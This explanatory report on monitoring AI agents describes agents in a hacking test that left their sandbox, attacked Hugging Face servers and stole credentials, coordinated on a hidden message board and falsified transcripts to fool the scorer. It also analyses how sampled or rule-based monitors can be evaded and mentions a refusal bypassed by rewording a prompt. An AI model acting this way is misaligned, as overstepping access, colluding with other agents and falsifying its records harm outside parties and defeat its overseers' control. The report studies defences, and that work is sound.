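In this account, published on July 20, OpenAI wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention since access to the model resumed several weeks earlier. On the same day, OpenAI's security staff found evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

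### The attack of July 11–13

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

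Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had shared an improvised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that these agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

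The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. OpenAI's timeline makes it possible to calculate how long the main steps took:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents regain internet access (July 8) | First theft of Hugging Face credentials (July 11) | 3 days 4.5 hours |
| An agent uploads a malicious file to Hugging Face | A server returns secret credentials | 3 minutes |
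| The same upload | Other agents receive the credentials | 29 minutes |
| First command on a Hugging Face server | Administrator-level access to several clusters of servers | Under 13 hours |
| First theft of credentials | OpenAI's security alert (July 19) | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI's security alert | Staff begin stopping the test runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

An alert half an hour after the malicious upload would have been too late to keep the credentials from other agents but would have left most of a day to limit the damage. An alert half an hour after the agents regained internet access would have come three days before the first theft.

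Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, as summarised by Dubach, records 17,613 actions and puts the end of the agents' access at July 13, six days before OpenAI's alert. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on July 20, when OpenAI's staff found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack.

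### Which warnings existed, and who acted on them

OpenAI's account includes three warnings before the July 19 alert, going back to late May, when agents in training runs had begun to use the same kind of message board.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or its significance |
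| June 27 | A cybersecurity tool detected an agent scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after agents had overloaded an internal service | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control, took the service offline and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7 |
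| July 19 | A cybersecurity tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the runs that day and connected them to Hugging Face on July 20 |

The three automated alerts came from ordinary security and infrastructure monitoring, not from a model reading the agents' reasoning. The June 27 alert was correct and arrived two weeks before the attack. Staff identified the right agents and found that they were using a message board. Stopping that run would not by itself have prevented the July runs, but it might have led someone to ask why the agents were communicating. This alert would count as a success under the coverage formula, which has no term for a person who receives a correct warning in time and lets the agent continue.

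The test may have made the decision harder, because agents in a hacking test are generally expected to scan networks. Staff had to decide whether these agents were attacking the wrong target, not just whether they were attacking.

On July 5, staff repaired the flaws they knew about. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board, but the agents still tended to look for one. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

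Staff responded much faster on July 19, but agents were still active during the investigation. The alert came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Within two hours and 40 minutes, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the cybersecurity tool that had raised the alert. All three automated alerts fell on a weekend, as did most of the attack. OpenAI doesn't report whether the timing slowed the staff's response.

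### What the 99.9% was a percentage of

OpenAI states that its reasoning monitors "did not run on the evaluations" in the July attack. The March figure counted internal coding traffic, but the 1,200 agents on the message board were taking a test, so the figure could be accurate and still include none of them.

Suppose a company runs a million coding sessions and a million research runs each month. Its monitor reads 999,000 of the coding sessions and none of the research runs, so it covers 99.9% of coding sessions but only about 50% of all agent work. If a research run is ten times as likely as a coding session to contain a harmful action, perhaps because safeguards are off and the tasks are harder, only about 9% of harmful actions occur in sessions the monitor reads (0.999 ÷ 11). The reasoning monitor covered none of the agent activity in the attack on Hugging Face.

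In August OpenAI reported that, before the incident, it had monitored "many" of its frontier training runs and "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use. "A significant majority" is hard to compare with the 99.9% figure. Coverage may have fallen, the company may have counted a wider range of coding tools, or the wording may be imprecise.

OpenAI also does not specify in any of its reports whether the monitored training runs included those of May and June, in which agents first built a message board. If those runs were not monitored, the problem was coverage, and monitoring more runs would fix it. If they were monitored, either the monitor failed to recognise the behaviour or nobody acted on its alarms, and extending the same monitor to more runs would help much less.

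### The wider monitor and its half-hour clocks

OpenAI announced a new monitoring system in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026). The system first runs activation probes at every token the model writes. The probes escalate suspicious activity to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power and examine the agent's reasoning, tool calls and the full sequence of events.

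OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Human review therefore fails closed, meaning that uncertainty leads to a pause. In June, before this rule, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

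If both steps take the full time allowed, an agent could keep working for an hour after the system flags the problem. At the average rate in METR's data, the agents on the message board would have exchanged about 550 messages and files in that hour. The total delay could be longer, because the first time limit starts when the system flags the activity, not when the agent acts. OpenAI could still meet its target even if the investigators needed two hours to recognise a slow attack. Its reports don't give measured times between an agent's action and the alert.

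OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond. The company eventually wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases. That would remove the second half-hour, but each false alarm would then stop legitimate research before anyone had checked the alarm.

### How far the new coverage extends

OpenAI aims to monitor the reasoning in every workload where a model has tools. As of August, its requirement was narrower, covering all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that gave tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI was preparing to release, the requirement covered every use with tools.

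OpenAI has not published a new coverage percentage, and in late August it described the wider monitoring as still "ramping up". It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met new security standards. These pauses also raise coverage, because a workload that isn't running can't go unmonitored. A later percentage would be easier to interpret if OpenAI also reported how much work was still on hold.

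Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the share varies a lot between workloads. Because the percentage applies only to monitored inference, the system would add about 10% to the company's total inference compute if it covered half of that inference. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI does not intend to bill customers for it.

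Anthropic's final design for checking chat replies also starts with a probe, but adds only about 1% to compute. The difference is probably in the later stages. If the probes use almost no compute, the two-stage formula gives e × c2 ≈ 0.2, where e is the escalation rate and c2 is the compute used by an investigation divided by the compute used by the run it examines. For example, the escalation rate would be 10% if investigations used twice as much compute as the run. OpenAI has not published either number.

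Late detection also costs money. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the attack. METR estimates that its own, much smaller investigation used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI supplied. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable".

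### Would the new monitor have prevented the attack?

OpenAI claims that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents' reasoning included passages that a fairly simple monitor could have flagged. One agent that read the message board and left wrote that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Another, which stayed, noted that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized".

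But OpenAI made the claim with hindsight. It used what it learned in the investigation to improve the monitors it used to search past runs, and it does not explain how much the deployed monitor benefits from the same tuning. It also gives no false-alarm rate for hacking tests, where agents write about exploits all the time. METR did not check the claim, because OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside METR's scope. Paging someone a day in advance also helps only if that person stops the run.

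OpenAI also applied its auto-review system to some of the recorded runs. In Codex, the company's coding agent, this system is a blocking check: a second model reviews each tool call that needs elevated permissions before the call runs. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Stopping an agent at its first dangerous action would have been safer than paging someone afterwards. In a hacking test, however, the check would have to allow attacks on the assigned target and block all others, or it would spoil the measurement.

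Any monitor that relies on transcripts also needs them to be accurate. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it appear that they had run a different command. The falsification was small in scale, and the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. Both findings may be true if a log correctly records the command an agent issued but not what the command did. A monitor that read only the commands could then have approved one while the computer ran another, but the agents discussed these attempts openly in their reasoning, which would have warned a monitor that read it.

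## Sampling: checking only a fraction of actions

OpenAI reported reviewing nearly all of its internal coding traffic, but many operators check far less. Kamal Hathi, general manager of the software company Splunk, told Asharq Al-Awsat in September 2026 that some systems evaluate only 10 or 20% of agents' actions, because a language-model judge is too slow and expensive to run on all of them. Hathi has a commercial interest in saying so. ITmedia's *AIにコードを書かせ放題で大丈夫* reports that Splunk began general sales of its own agent monitor, which uses small language models, at the conference where he gave the interview.

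Splunk's estimates of how much operators check vary. Lacey's *The Tokenomics of Trust*, an article for the company, puts it at perhaps 10% of traffic and often less, while Splunk's *Eval-G1 evaluation models* gives 1 to 5%. Neither cites a survey. Amazon's settings are better evidence that sampling is normal. According to AWS's *Create online evaluation*, customers can have 0.01% to 100% of an agent's sessions evaluated, and the default is 10%. The evaluators in Amazon's examples measure helpfulness and whether the agent reached its goal, so much of this sampling concerns quality rather than security.

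The sampling rate is also easy to set wrong. In one of Amazon's code examples, a value of 1.0 means 1%. A developer who takes it to mean 100% would leave 99 sessions in 100 unchecked.

### What it costs to check everything

In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) identify three costs of monitoring agents: storing logs, running judges and reviewing alerts. Their example is a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. A full log would hold every model call, reasoning step and tool call, and they argue that storing and processing it all becomes impractical.

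There is some evidence that storage is expensive. Splunk surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals, and Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports that in 57% of organisations, monitoring now costs more than the infrastructure it monitors. Half had received an unexpected bill for monitoring data that year. These figures cover IT monitoring in general and come from a company that sells it. Snowflake's *Improve AI Performance, Quality and Cost with Agent Observability* (2026), also from a vendor, explains that agents produce longer records than ordinary software and that teams often sample or discard data to save money.

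Discarding records is worse than leaving them unread. If an operator stores every session but checks only a tenth of them, an investigator can still review the rest after an incident.

Srikumar and Nguyen cite the overhead of Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers to illustrate the cost of judging. Lacey claims that a large general-purpose judge costs nearly as much to run as the agent it judges. If so, judging every action would almost double the bill, and judging a tenth of them would add about 10%.

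The evidence on alert review comes from ordinary cybersecurity. Srikumar and Nguyen write that 71% of security analysts experience burnout. The figure goes back to *Voice of the SOC Analyst* (2022), a survey of 468 analysts by Tines, a company that sells security automation, as Dark Reading reported. Tines' follow-up survey (2023) put burnout at 63%. Burnout has many causes, and neither figure measures how many real attacks tired analysts miss.

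A cheaper judge reduces only the second of these costs. Lacey states that Splunk's small models cost about 97% less than a large judge, so they could check every action for less than a third of what the large judge would cost to check 10%. A large judge that recognises 80% of harmful actions but checks only a tenth of them catches 8%, so a small model that checks everything would catch more even if it recognised only 9%. But checking everything would also raise more false alarms. If an agent takes 100,000 harmless actions a day and either monitor wrongly flags 1% of those it checks, the 10% sample produces 100 false alarms and full coverage produces 1,000, which would take reviewers about 83 hours a day at five minutes each.

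### The chance of detecting at least one harmful action

Suppose an operator checks each action with probability s, the sampling rate, and the monitor recognises a share r of the harmful actions it examines. A harmful action is detected only if both happen, so the chance is s × r. It escapes with probability 1 − s × r, and n independent harmful actions all escape with probability (1 − s × r)^n. Therefore

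chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − s × r)^n.

With sampling rate s and recall r, it takes an average of 1 ÷ (s × r) harmful actions to get the first detection. If s is 10% and r is 80%, the operator has an 8% chance of detecting any given harmful action and a 57% chance of detecting at least one of ten. The first detection then takes an average of 12.5 harmful actions. The table keeps recall at 80% and varies the sampling rate.

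| Sampling rate | One harmful action detected | At least one of ten detected | Average position of first detection | Harmful actions needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 8% | 125th | 373 |
| 10% | 8% | 57% | 12.5th | 36 |
| 20% | 16% | 83% | 6.25th | 18 |
| 100% | 80% | Nearly 100% | 1.25th | 2 |

Detecting one of ten harmful actions doesn't stop the other nine. At a 10% sampling rate, an average of 6.5 of the ten would take effect even if the sampled checks are blocking checks and the operator shuts the agent down at the first detection. More would take effect if the operator checks actions afterwards.

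### Linked actions, rare attacks and informed attackers

The formula assumes that the operator decides separately whether to check each action, but many systems decide once per run. Sentry's *Sample AI traces at 100% without sampling everything* describes a developer who was investigating a failed tool call and found that a 10% sampling rate had discarded the steps he needed. The software had decided at the start of the run whether to keep all of its steps or none.

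If all ten harmful actions belong to one run, the operator has a 10% chance of recording all of them and a 90% chance of recording none. The chance of detection is then s × [1 − (1 − r)^n], or about 10% instead of 57%. An operator who decides at the start of a run whether to record it also can't take account of anything suspicious the agent does later.

Sampling individual actions causes a different problem when the harm takes two steps. If an agent reads a customer list and later posts it in public, a judge that is given only the sampled actions would receive both steps 1% of the time. An operator can avoid this by sampling which actions to judge but giving the judge the whole history of the run, which requires keeping that history.

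The monitor's mistakes are also correlated. Suppose it always recognises four of five equally common kinds of attack and never recognises the fifth, so its recall is 80%. An attacker who repeats one action 100 times has a 20% chance of having picked the kind it misses and escaping detection, whereas the formula gives a chance of about 0.02%.

Sampling is slow to catch rare attacks. At a 10% sampling rate and 80% recall, if an agent takes one harmful action a month, the first detection comes after about a year on average. A sample without alarms is also weak evidence of safety. At the same rates, a day with 36 harmful actions would pass without a detection about one time in 20.

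An attacker who knows that the operator checks every tenth action can confine the attack to the other nine. Random selection prevents this as long as the attacker can't predict or discover which actions will be checked. But an attacker can still do all the damage in one action, which goes undetected 92% of the time.

A random 10% sample is as likely to include an unusual run as an ordinary one, so Lacey is wrong that it "will almost never land on the run that matters" because that run is unusual. Still, a one-in-ten chance of checking a run that wipes a database is poor protection.

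### Random and risk-based selection

An operator can use the same number of checks on the actions most likely to do harm. If the riskiest 10% of actions contain 90% of the harmful ones, and the monitor recognises 80% of the harmful actions it examines, it catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of them all, nine times the 8% it would catch by checking a random 10%. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend a coarser version, in which a company monitors an agent that runs compliance checks on loans more closely than one that summarises meeting notes. They compare this to a hospital, which should decide how closely to monitor patients by how ill they are, not by the price of sensors.

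The 72% depends entirely on the 90%, which operators rarely know. Claude Code's auto mode also selects actions by risk, since ordinary file edits skip its classifier. In the independent test described earlier, the classifier received 63% of the actions that would change something and 64% of the unsafe ones, so the selection was no better than chance on those tasks.

Risk-based selection also catches nothing from an attacker who learns which actions the rule skips and uses only those, while a random 10% sample would still catch 8% of the attack. Combining the two methods reduces this risk. An operator could check the riskiest 9% of actions, which contain 88% of the harmful ones, and use the remaining checking capacity on a random 1.1% of the rest. The share of harmful actions caught would fall only from 72% to about 70.5%. If an attacker then moved 1,000 harmful actions a year to the part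 that the rule skips, the random checks would detect about nine of them, enough to warn the operator that the rule has a gap.

### Fixed rules that choose actions for a blocking audit

In an October 2026 experiment, Zhang, Yang and Xu measured how much detection is lost with a risk-based rule. Their paper, *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, describes a two-stage blocking check in which fixed rules examine every pending action and send some to a language-model judge.

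Some rules apply to a single action, such as its type or the text of a command. Others match a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's context and then a transfer to the outside. When a rule fires, the judge receives the task, the agent's recent history and a description of the rule, and returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the system flags the run, blocks the action and shuts the agent down.

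A language model wrote the rules. It began with a single rule that selected every action capable of changing something or sending information out. Over five rounds, it received examples of mistakes and proposed new rules and new instructions for the judge. The researchers accepted a revision only if it increased

J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × (C ÷ C0),

where TPR is the share of harmful runs flagged, FPR is the share of harmless runs flagged, C is the number of tokens the audits use per run, and C0 is the number they used with the first rule. Halving token use from its starting level is therefore worth as much as five percentage points of detection.

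The main test replayed 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks in which some requests are malicious and simulated colleagues may pressure the agent to do something unsafe. Of these runs, 81 were harmful.

| Actions sent to the judge | Harmful runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
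| Chosen by the first rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Chosen by the tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned rules cut audits by 71% and tokens by 69%. They kept 56 of the 66 detections that full auditing made and detected three harmful runs that it missed. If only one action in each harmful run had revealed the harm, auditing a random 29% of actions would have kept about 19 of the 66. Zhang and colleagues don't report the delay, but if each audit took 3.3 seconds, as AgentBouncer's arbiter did, the wait would fall from about 27 seconds per run to about 8.

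Selection may not explain all of the difference between the rows. The first rule detected less than half as many harmful runs as full auditing, a surprisingly large loss given that it required only 19% fewer audits. Tuning also changed the judge's instructions, so the improvement from 37.0% to 72.8% reflects both better selection and better judging.

Full auditing detected ten harmful runs that the tuned system missed. In five of them, the judge examined the relevant actions but was too lenient. In the other five, the rules never selected the action that had led to detection:

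- an upgrade to a software dependency
- a call to a Python interface that was not on the rules' keyword list
- a final report, which no rule covered
- two clicks in a web browser

The clicks are the hardest to fix. The log recorded each button or link only as a number, so the rules could not distinguish a click on "Delete" from a click on "Next". The operator would have to either send every click to the judge or record the text of each button or link. A longer keyword list would have caught the Python call, but an attacker who knew the list could use another interface.

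The detection rates also include audits that the judge refused to perform. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic's safeguards rejected some requests because the agent's history contained harmful material. In one case, the cause was a task asking for screenshots to be taken "silently", and removing that word was enough to get an answer. The researchers counted each refusal as a detection, in line with a fail-closed policy. Without refusals, the tuned system would have detected at least 55.6% of harmful runs and full auditing at least 64.2%. (The true figures could be higher, because auditing stopped at the refusal.)

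Counting refusals worked well here because 14 of the 15 affected runs in the tuned system were harmful. A company whose agents routinely investigate malware would probably have many harmless runs stopped this way.

The tuned system raised false alarms on 4 of 68 harmless runs in the final test but on 8 of 33 in an earlier validation test. Each false alarm would have shut down an agent doing legitimate work. The researchers kept only runs on which the benchmark's two labelling methods agreed, which makes the labels more reliable but probably removes many of the difficult cases.

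In two further tests with groups of cooperating agents, the system detected all 20 attacks, flagged none of the 20 harmless runs, and used 82% and 86% fewer tokens than full auditing. Most of the saving came from the harmless runs, in which the rules almost never called the judge. Ordinary traffic is mostly harmless, so an operator might save more than the 69% in the main test. But the harmless runs included no legitimate sensitive operations, such as authorised deletions, which would trigger the rules in real use.

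### Where sampling works: memory errors in deployed software

Google, Apple and other companies use a much lower sampling rate to find security faults in software already on people's devices. Programs written in C and C++ request blocks of memory and release them after use. A faulty program may write past the end of a block or use one it has already released, and attackers can exploit both mistakes.

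Checking every memory access with AddressSanitizer, a standard testing tool, makes a program two to four times slower, according to Trail of Bits' *Use GWP-ASan to detect exploits in production environments* (2025). GWP-ASan, which Google first deployed in 2018, instead checks a random sample of memory blocks, typically less than 0.1%. It places each sampled block between two guard pages, which are memory the program may not touch. If the program runs past the block into a guard page, the processor stops it and GWP-ASan records where the error happened. When the program releases the block, GWP-ASan makes that memory inaccessible too, so any later use also triggers a report.

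The slowdown grows with the sampling rate. Trail of Bits timed a small program that mostly requests and releases memory. The program took 0.07 seconds without GWP-ASan, 0.09 when GWP-ASan guarded one memory block in 1,000, 2.1 when it guarded one in ten, and 23.5 when it guarded every block.

*GWP-ASan* (Serebryany, Denton and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers fixed more than 300 faults the tool found in Google's server software in 2019, and more than 550 in 2023. Apple's version has found an average of 2.1 new faults a day since April 2021. Developers judged 176 of 271 faults reported in Chrome to be possibly exploitable.

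The same formula explains why this works. Suppose GWP-ASan detects a fault one time in 1,000. If the fault occurs ten times, the chance of detecting it at least once is about 1%. If it occurs 10,000 times across millions of devices, the chance is over 99.99%. Developers need only one good report, because the fix goes to every user. Apple closed 13 of 3,748 reports without a resolution.

The chance of catching a particular attack is still one in 1,000. For this reason, Serebryany and colleagues state that GWP-ASan is "not a security mitigation tool". About half of the faults it found were reported only once, so the researchers suspect that it missed many other uncommon faults. In many Android apps, GWP-ASan reports an error but lets the app continue so that users don't suffer crashes, which means an attack may succeed even after the error is detected.

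The Linux kernel's version of the tool selects by time, guarding one memory block every 100 milliseconds by default. This keeps the overhead predictable even if a malicious program requests memory constantly. An agent operator could likewise limit checks to 100 a minute, but an attacker could then reduce the share of actions checked by having the agent make extra harmless calls. At 1,000 actions a minute, the operator checks 10%. If the attacker adds 99,000 harmless calls a minute, the share falls to 0.1%.

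Some agent failures, like memory faults, recur across many users, so a small sample will find them. For example, a coding agent might regularly misread "clean up old branches" and delete shared work. Once the developer knows about the mistake, they can change the agent's instructions or restrict the tool for everyone. Diagnosis may be harder than with GWP-ASan because an agent may behave differently when the developer repeats the task, so the sample should include the complete record of each run.

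Sampling also works well for measuring how often such a mistake happens. The precision depends mainly on the number of runs sampled, so Lacey's claim that a 10% sample is too noisy to follow changes in quality does not always hold. With a million runs a month, a 10% random sample would measure a 5% failure rate to within about 0.14 percentage points. With 1,000 runs a month, the sample would be 100 runs and the margin about four points, so the operator would do better to check all 1,000.

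## Automated trading: checks before each order required by law

Since July 2011, US stockbrokers have had to run certain checks on every order, not just a sample, before it reaches an exchange. This applies even to orders from programs that trade in thousandths or millionths of a second. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted the requirement in November 2010 as Rule 15c3-5.

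### Why traders wanted to skip the checks

An investment fund that isn't a member of an exchange trades there under a broker's identification code, and the broker is legally responsible for every order sent under that code. Normally the fund's orders pass through the broker's computers, where the broker can check them. Under "sponsored access", the orders go straight to the exchange. If nobody checks them on the way, traders call the access "naked". The SEC release that adopted the rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, cites an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of daily trading volume in US stocks.

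Naked access could lower fees and help keep trading strategies confidential, and it saved time. Some trading systems responded in less than a millisecond, and a firm whose profit depends on reacting first can lose that profit by waiting for a broker's check. One commenter told the SEC that the added delay would make some smaller firms' trading programs ineffective.

The same speed makes an unchecked error expensive. Programs could send more than 1,000 orders a second. If a faulty program repeated an order for 300 shares at $20 each at that rate, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send at least 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

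Some brokers refused to offer naked access because of this risk, but the SEC worried that competition would force them to. A broker that adds a check when its rivals don't becomes slower than them and may lose customers. Requiring every broker to check removes that disadvantage. Wedbush Securities, a broker, made this argument in its comments on the proposed rule.

### What a broker must check first

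The rule requires automatic controls that are "reasonably designed" to reject an order if

- it would take the customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- its price or size is outside set bounds, or it appears to duplicate another order
- it breaks a regulation that applies before an order is entered, such as a halt in trading
- the customer or broker is not allowed to trade that security.

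Brokers choose the limits, and may tolerate more apparent duplicates from a high-speed trader than from someone saving for retirement. But a broker can't let the customer control the checks, because the customer would then be policing itself. (A customer that is also a registered broker can take over some of the regulatory checks, though not the financial ones.)

Several commenters wanted more flexibility in how brokers count orders towards the credit limit. One proposed counting only completed trades and blocking further orders once those trades exceeded the limit. The SEC refused because a fast program can build up too much exposure before its trades are counted. Brokers must count orders as they are entered, but may discount them to reflect how likely they are to be completed. If a firm has $5 million in open orders and usually completes 10% of them, the broker could count $500,000.

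A broker can also divide a customer's limit among exchanges. A $1 million limit split equally among five exchanges would give each $200,000, and the customer could not move an unused part from one exchange to another. This wastes some of the limit, but the check at each exchange doesn't need to wait for information from the other four.

### Delay and cost

The SEC accepted that the checks would slow trading, could reduce the number of willing buyers and sellers, and might drive some small firms out of business. It concluded that preventing unchecked access justified these drawbacks, and it did not exempt small brokers. Its cost analysis does not quantify the added delay.

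The checks have to be very fast, however. A control that handles 1,000 orders a second, one at a time, has less than a millisecond for each. A check that compares a few numbers can finish in that time. Microsoft's rule engine for agents, for example, evaluates its rules in under 0.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. If each order instead went to a language-model judge that took half a second, about 500 orders would be waiting for a verdict at any moment.

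The SEC limited the delay for orders that one exchange forwards to another for a better price. The broker that carries such an order generally doesn't have to repeat the full set of checks the order has just passed, but it must still screen for errors and duplicates, which could arise during forwarding.

The SEC estimated that the rule would cost 1,375 brokers a total of $114.4 million to set up and $112.9 million a year to maintain, or about $82,000 a year per broker. Brokers who commented gave figures from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year. The SEC replied that its figures were averages, and that about 95% of brokers would only have to upgrade systems they already had.

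### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, more than a year after the rule took effect, a software error at Knight sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the details. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

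The error was in a router called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

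In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the installation. The new code used the same on-off flag that had once activated Power Peg. When customers' orders arrived with the flag switched on, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it.

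Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Senior staff noticed the growing positions at once but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

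When the orders stopped, Knight held $3.5 billion in shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion in shares it didn't own. Closing these positions cost more than $460 million. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### What a check before each order could have stopped

Limits on single orders would have done little. Knight's trades averaged about 99 shares, so almost any size limit would have allowed them. Knight capped prices at 9.5% above or below the market, but the cap did not apply to orders for the day's first auction that arrived before the opening, including the 212 customer orders.

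Two checks that keep a running total would have worked much better. One would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. If a customer orders 500 shares and SMARS has already bought 500, any further purchase for that order is a mistake. This check could have blocked the first surplus order even if no one understood the fault.

The other was a limit on total exposure. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. The combined positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so the limit would have stopped the router in about a second if it had blocked further orders. A company-wide limit of $200 million would have stopped it in about 80 seconds, and the loss might have been around $14 million.

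A hard limit can also stop legitimate orders by mistake. SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so a false alarm would have held up many genuine customers.

Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, but those checks could not detect an error that arose inside it. The SEC found that Knight needed a control immediately before orders left for the market. Similarly, a check on the command an AI agent uses to start a script may miss what the script does.

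### What faster people could have stopped

Staff had 89 minutes between the first email and the opening of the market. If someone had found the eighth server in that time, Knight might have lost nothing. After the opening, each minute of delay was extremely expensive. The table shows the estimated trades and losses if staff had disconnected the router sooner, assuming that both accumulated evenly over the 45 minutes.

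| Time until the router stops | Unwanted trades | Combined positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7,400 | $12 million | $0.9 million |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $150 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | 440,000 | $740 million | $51 million |
| 30 minutes | 2.7 million | $4.4 billion | $307 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The early rows probably overstate the losses, since only one server was faulty until staff removed the new code from the others. Even so, a team could have noticed the problem, agreed on what to do and disconnected the router in five minutes, which is quick by most standards, and still have lost tens of millions of dollars.

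Knight's monitoring made a fast response harder. The main tool for tracking positions raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its reports were inaccurate during the incident.

Knight also had a warning the year before. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used test data by mistake when the market opened, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

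### Alerts within five seconds in the European Union

European rules for firms that trade by algorithm set separate requirements for checks before an order, monitoring during trading, and surveillance afterwards. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) justifies the separation on the grounds that different types of risk need different controls.

Article 15 requires firms to have price collars, which automatically block or cancel orders outside set prices, both for single orders and over a period of time. Firms must also limit the value and number of shares in an order. Better Regulation's *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry*, a page in a legal database, lists this version as applicable from January 3, 2018, with no known changes.

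Article 16, on real-time monitoring, requires alerts to reach staff within five seconds of the event. The firm must then act as soon as possible, withdrawing from the market in an orderly way if necessary. It must also regularly test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every market it is connected to. The European Commission calls this "kill functionality". Kill functionality would not have reversed Knight's completed trades, and the faulty router would have kept sending new orders unless someone had also disconnected it.

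| Control | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size limits | Before the order | Before the order |
| Monitoring by staff | Immediate reports of completed trades | Alerts within 5 seconds |
| Surveillance for market abuse | In a "timely fashion" | Alerts by the following day |

Both sets of rules therefore combine a narrow check that can block an order with broader checks that run later. The blocking check must be simple enough to run on every order, while surveillance staff can take hours to examine a pattern of trades.

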